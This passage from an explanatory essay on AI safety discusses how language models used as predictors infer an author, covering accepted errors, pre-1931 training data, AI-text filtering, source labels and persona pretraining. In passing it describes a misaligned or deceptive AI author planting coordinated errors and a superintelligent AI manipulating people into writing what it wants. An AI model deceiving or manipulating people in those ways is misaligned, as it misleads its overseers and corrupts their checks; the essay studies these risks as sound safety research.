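In a chat, the Assistant is already known to be an AI, so accepting mistakes could help only by changing which characters the Assistant draws on. Outside the chat format, a post-trained model can still behave much like a predictor. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued with lines of technical data. Developers who use a model this way have more reason to worry about which author it infers, but most people never use one this way.

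A user who accepts errors from an assistant also won't necessarily get the kind a human would make. Marks and colleagues mention models that were good at mathematics but claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". They suspect these mistakes come from the underlying model's limits rather than from the character it is meant to portray. An engineer correcting a draft therefore has reason to check even the steps that a competent colleague would never get wrong.

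### When the mistakes are dangerous

The strongest objection to leaving errors in a finished report is that the errors can do harm. If a report gives the wrong limit for a pressure valve, the mistake is just as dangerous when the author is human. In AI safety research, a miscalculation could make a monitoring system look reliable when it isn't.

In the example, 99% of human imitations contain a substantive error, while the chance of a misaligned ordinary AI author is below 0.1% whichever way the engineer asks. Accepting the errors to avoid that small risk makes sense only if a misaligned author would do vastly more damage than an ordinary mistake.

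One argument for accepting human-level errors is that honest mistakes are scattered, whereas a hostile author could put errors exactly where they would mislead. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on harms that require many coordinated errors, which are very unlikely to happen by chance. But its safety argument explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and one of those can burst a pipe. Correcting the draft protects against both kinds of error better than leaving errors in it. Asking for extra substantive mistakes in safety work is the worst choice, because checkers may miss some of them.

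### Training only on text from before AI

Developers could change what the predictor learns about authors instead of adjusting each request. The surest way to exclude AI text is to train only on old documents. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model trained this way should also assign a lower probability to a superintelligent AI already existing.

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its understanding of language and numbers was similar to that of an identical model trained on the modern web, but its average performance was worse. Removing questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap. When shown example computer programs, talkie could write correct new programs only if they were one line long or slight changes to an example.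 It would be little use for most modern technical reports. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's post-trained version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

Excluding later text proved difficult as well. Old books can have modern introductions, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its training text was also full of scanning errors, which made learning less efficient. A predictor trained on such pages might assign a low probability to a clean one, but little in its training text would connect that page with an AI author.

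AI influence returned in post-training, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in its practice conversations. After this process, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such influence in a 7.24-billion-parameter model by limiting its post-training answers to vocabulary from historical documents. This excludes modern words, but perhaps not every modern way of organising an answer.

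A cut-off just before chatbots became common would exclude much less knowledge, and users could put more recent facts in the prompt. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* predicts that the AI share of Common Crawl will keep growing, so developers who use such a cut-off would give up more of the available text each year.

Developers could also train on all available data and ask for documents from the past. An engineer could request a report dated 2015, as long as its contents would have made sense then. If the contents contradict the date, Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predictor might infer that the document is fictional, or that a deceptive AI had manipulated the past.

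### Keeping only human text

A less drastic approach is to keep recent text but remove everything AI wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that AI systems exist but that their writing never appears in its data. They see three problems: any AI text the filter misses is evidence against that conclusion, developers can't control exactly what a model learns, and a superintelligent AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants.

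Current detectors miss too much AI text. If developers filtered the English pages from August 2026 with a detector as accurate as Open Pangram, about one in eight of the remaining pages would contain AI text. A stricter filter would remove more AI text but also more human writing, possibly including the most polished.

*SynthSentry* (2026) aims to find AI text in collections of unknown origin without knowing which model produced it. The method needs a sample of text from before generative AI became widespread, and it assumes nobody is trying to evade detection. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary web pages, but not for text from the manipulative AI that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

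### Marking the source of each text

Labeling each document's source lets developers keep AI-written text in the training data while showing the model which text is AI-written. Hubinger and colleagues recommend labeling every training document with its date and web address, and committing never to train on a false label. Users could then request a document with a particular label, even though no such document exists.

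Imperfect labels can still help. Suppose training documents are labeled "human" or "AI", and the labels are right 99% of the time for both kinds. Asking for a report with the human label lowers the share of AI imitations in the example from 25% to 0.3%. If the engineer then keeps only flawless reports, the share rises to 14%, far below the 94% without labels. With labels that are right 99.9% of the time, it rises to only 1.6%. But accurate labels are as hard to obtain as an accurate filter.

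Web addresses are easier to obtain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's address in front of it made training more efficient and let users steer the model by adding an address to the prompt. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source. An address can therefore steer a predictor toward text from a site with professional editors, but those editors could still publish AI text.

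Training with labels can also make models worse at identifying what kind of text a short prompt comes from, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages. With longer prompts, these models did about as well as models trained without labels. An engineer who typed one unlabelled sentence might therefore get a worse report from a model trained with labels.

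Bengio and colleagues propose a more thorough system. It would record most training text as claims that somebody made, with their source and date, and reserve plain statements of fact for direct measurements, proven results and the like. "Reviewers found no errors" would become a record that someone wrote those words. Users would ask how probable a statement is, instead of asking for the text that some author would write about it. This avoids the question of the inferred author, but it produces probabilities rather than a 30-page report, so it seems better suited to checking a draft than to writing one. The proposal sets out what the labelling must achieve but doesn't yet include a finished method.

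Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used a marker to define an AI author instead of excluding one. They inserted short comments, written by another model in the voice of an assistant with good values, into about 10% of their training documents. The marker came before each comment and separated the assistant's voice from the surrounding text. Models trained this way from the start followed the intended values more closely and chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar dilemmas.

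When the researchers added the comments only near the end of pre-training, the models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards but didn't make better choices in the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their benefit from documents added in the last 10% of training. The two teams used different documents and tests, so it isn't clear how early a model needs to be trained on text showing a good AI character. In the newer study, the advantage of starting early grew with scale. On the dilemmas, it rose from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text.
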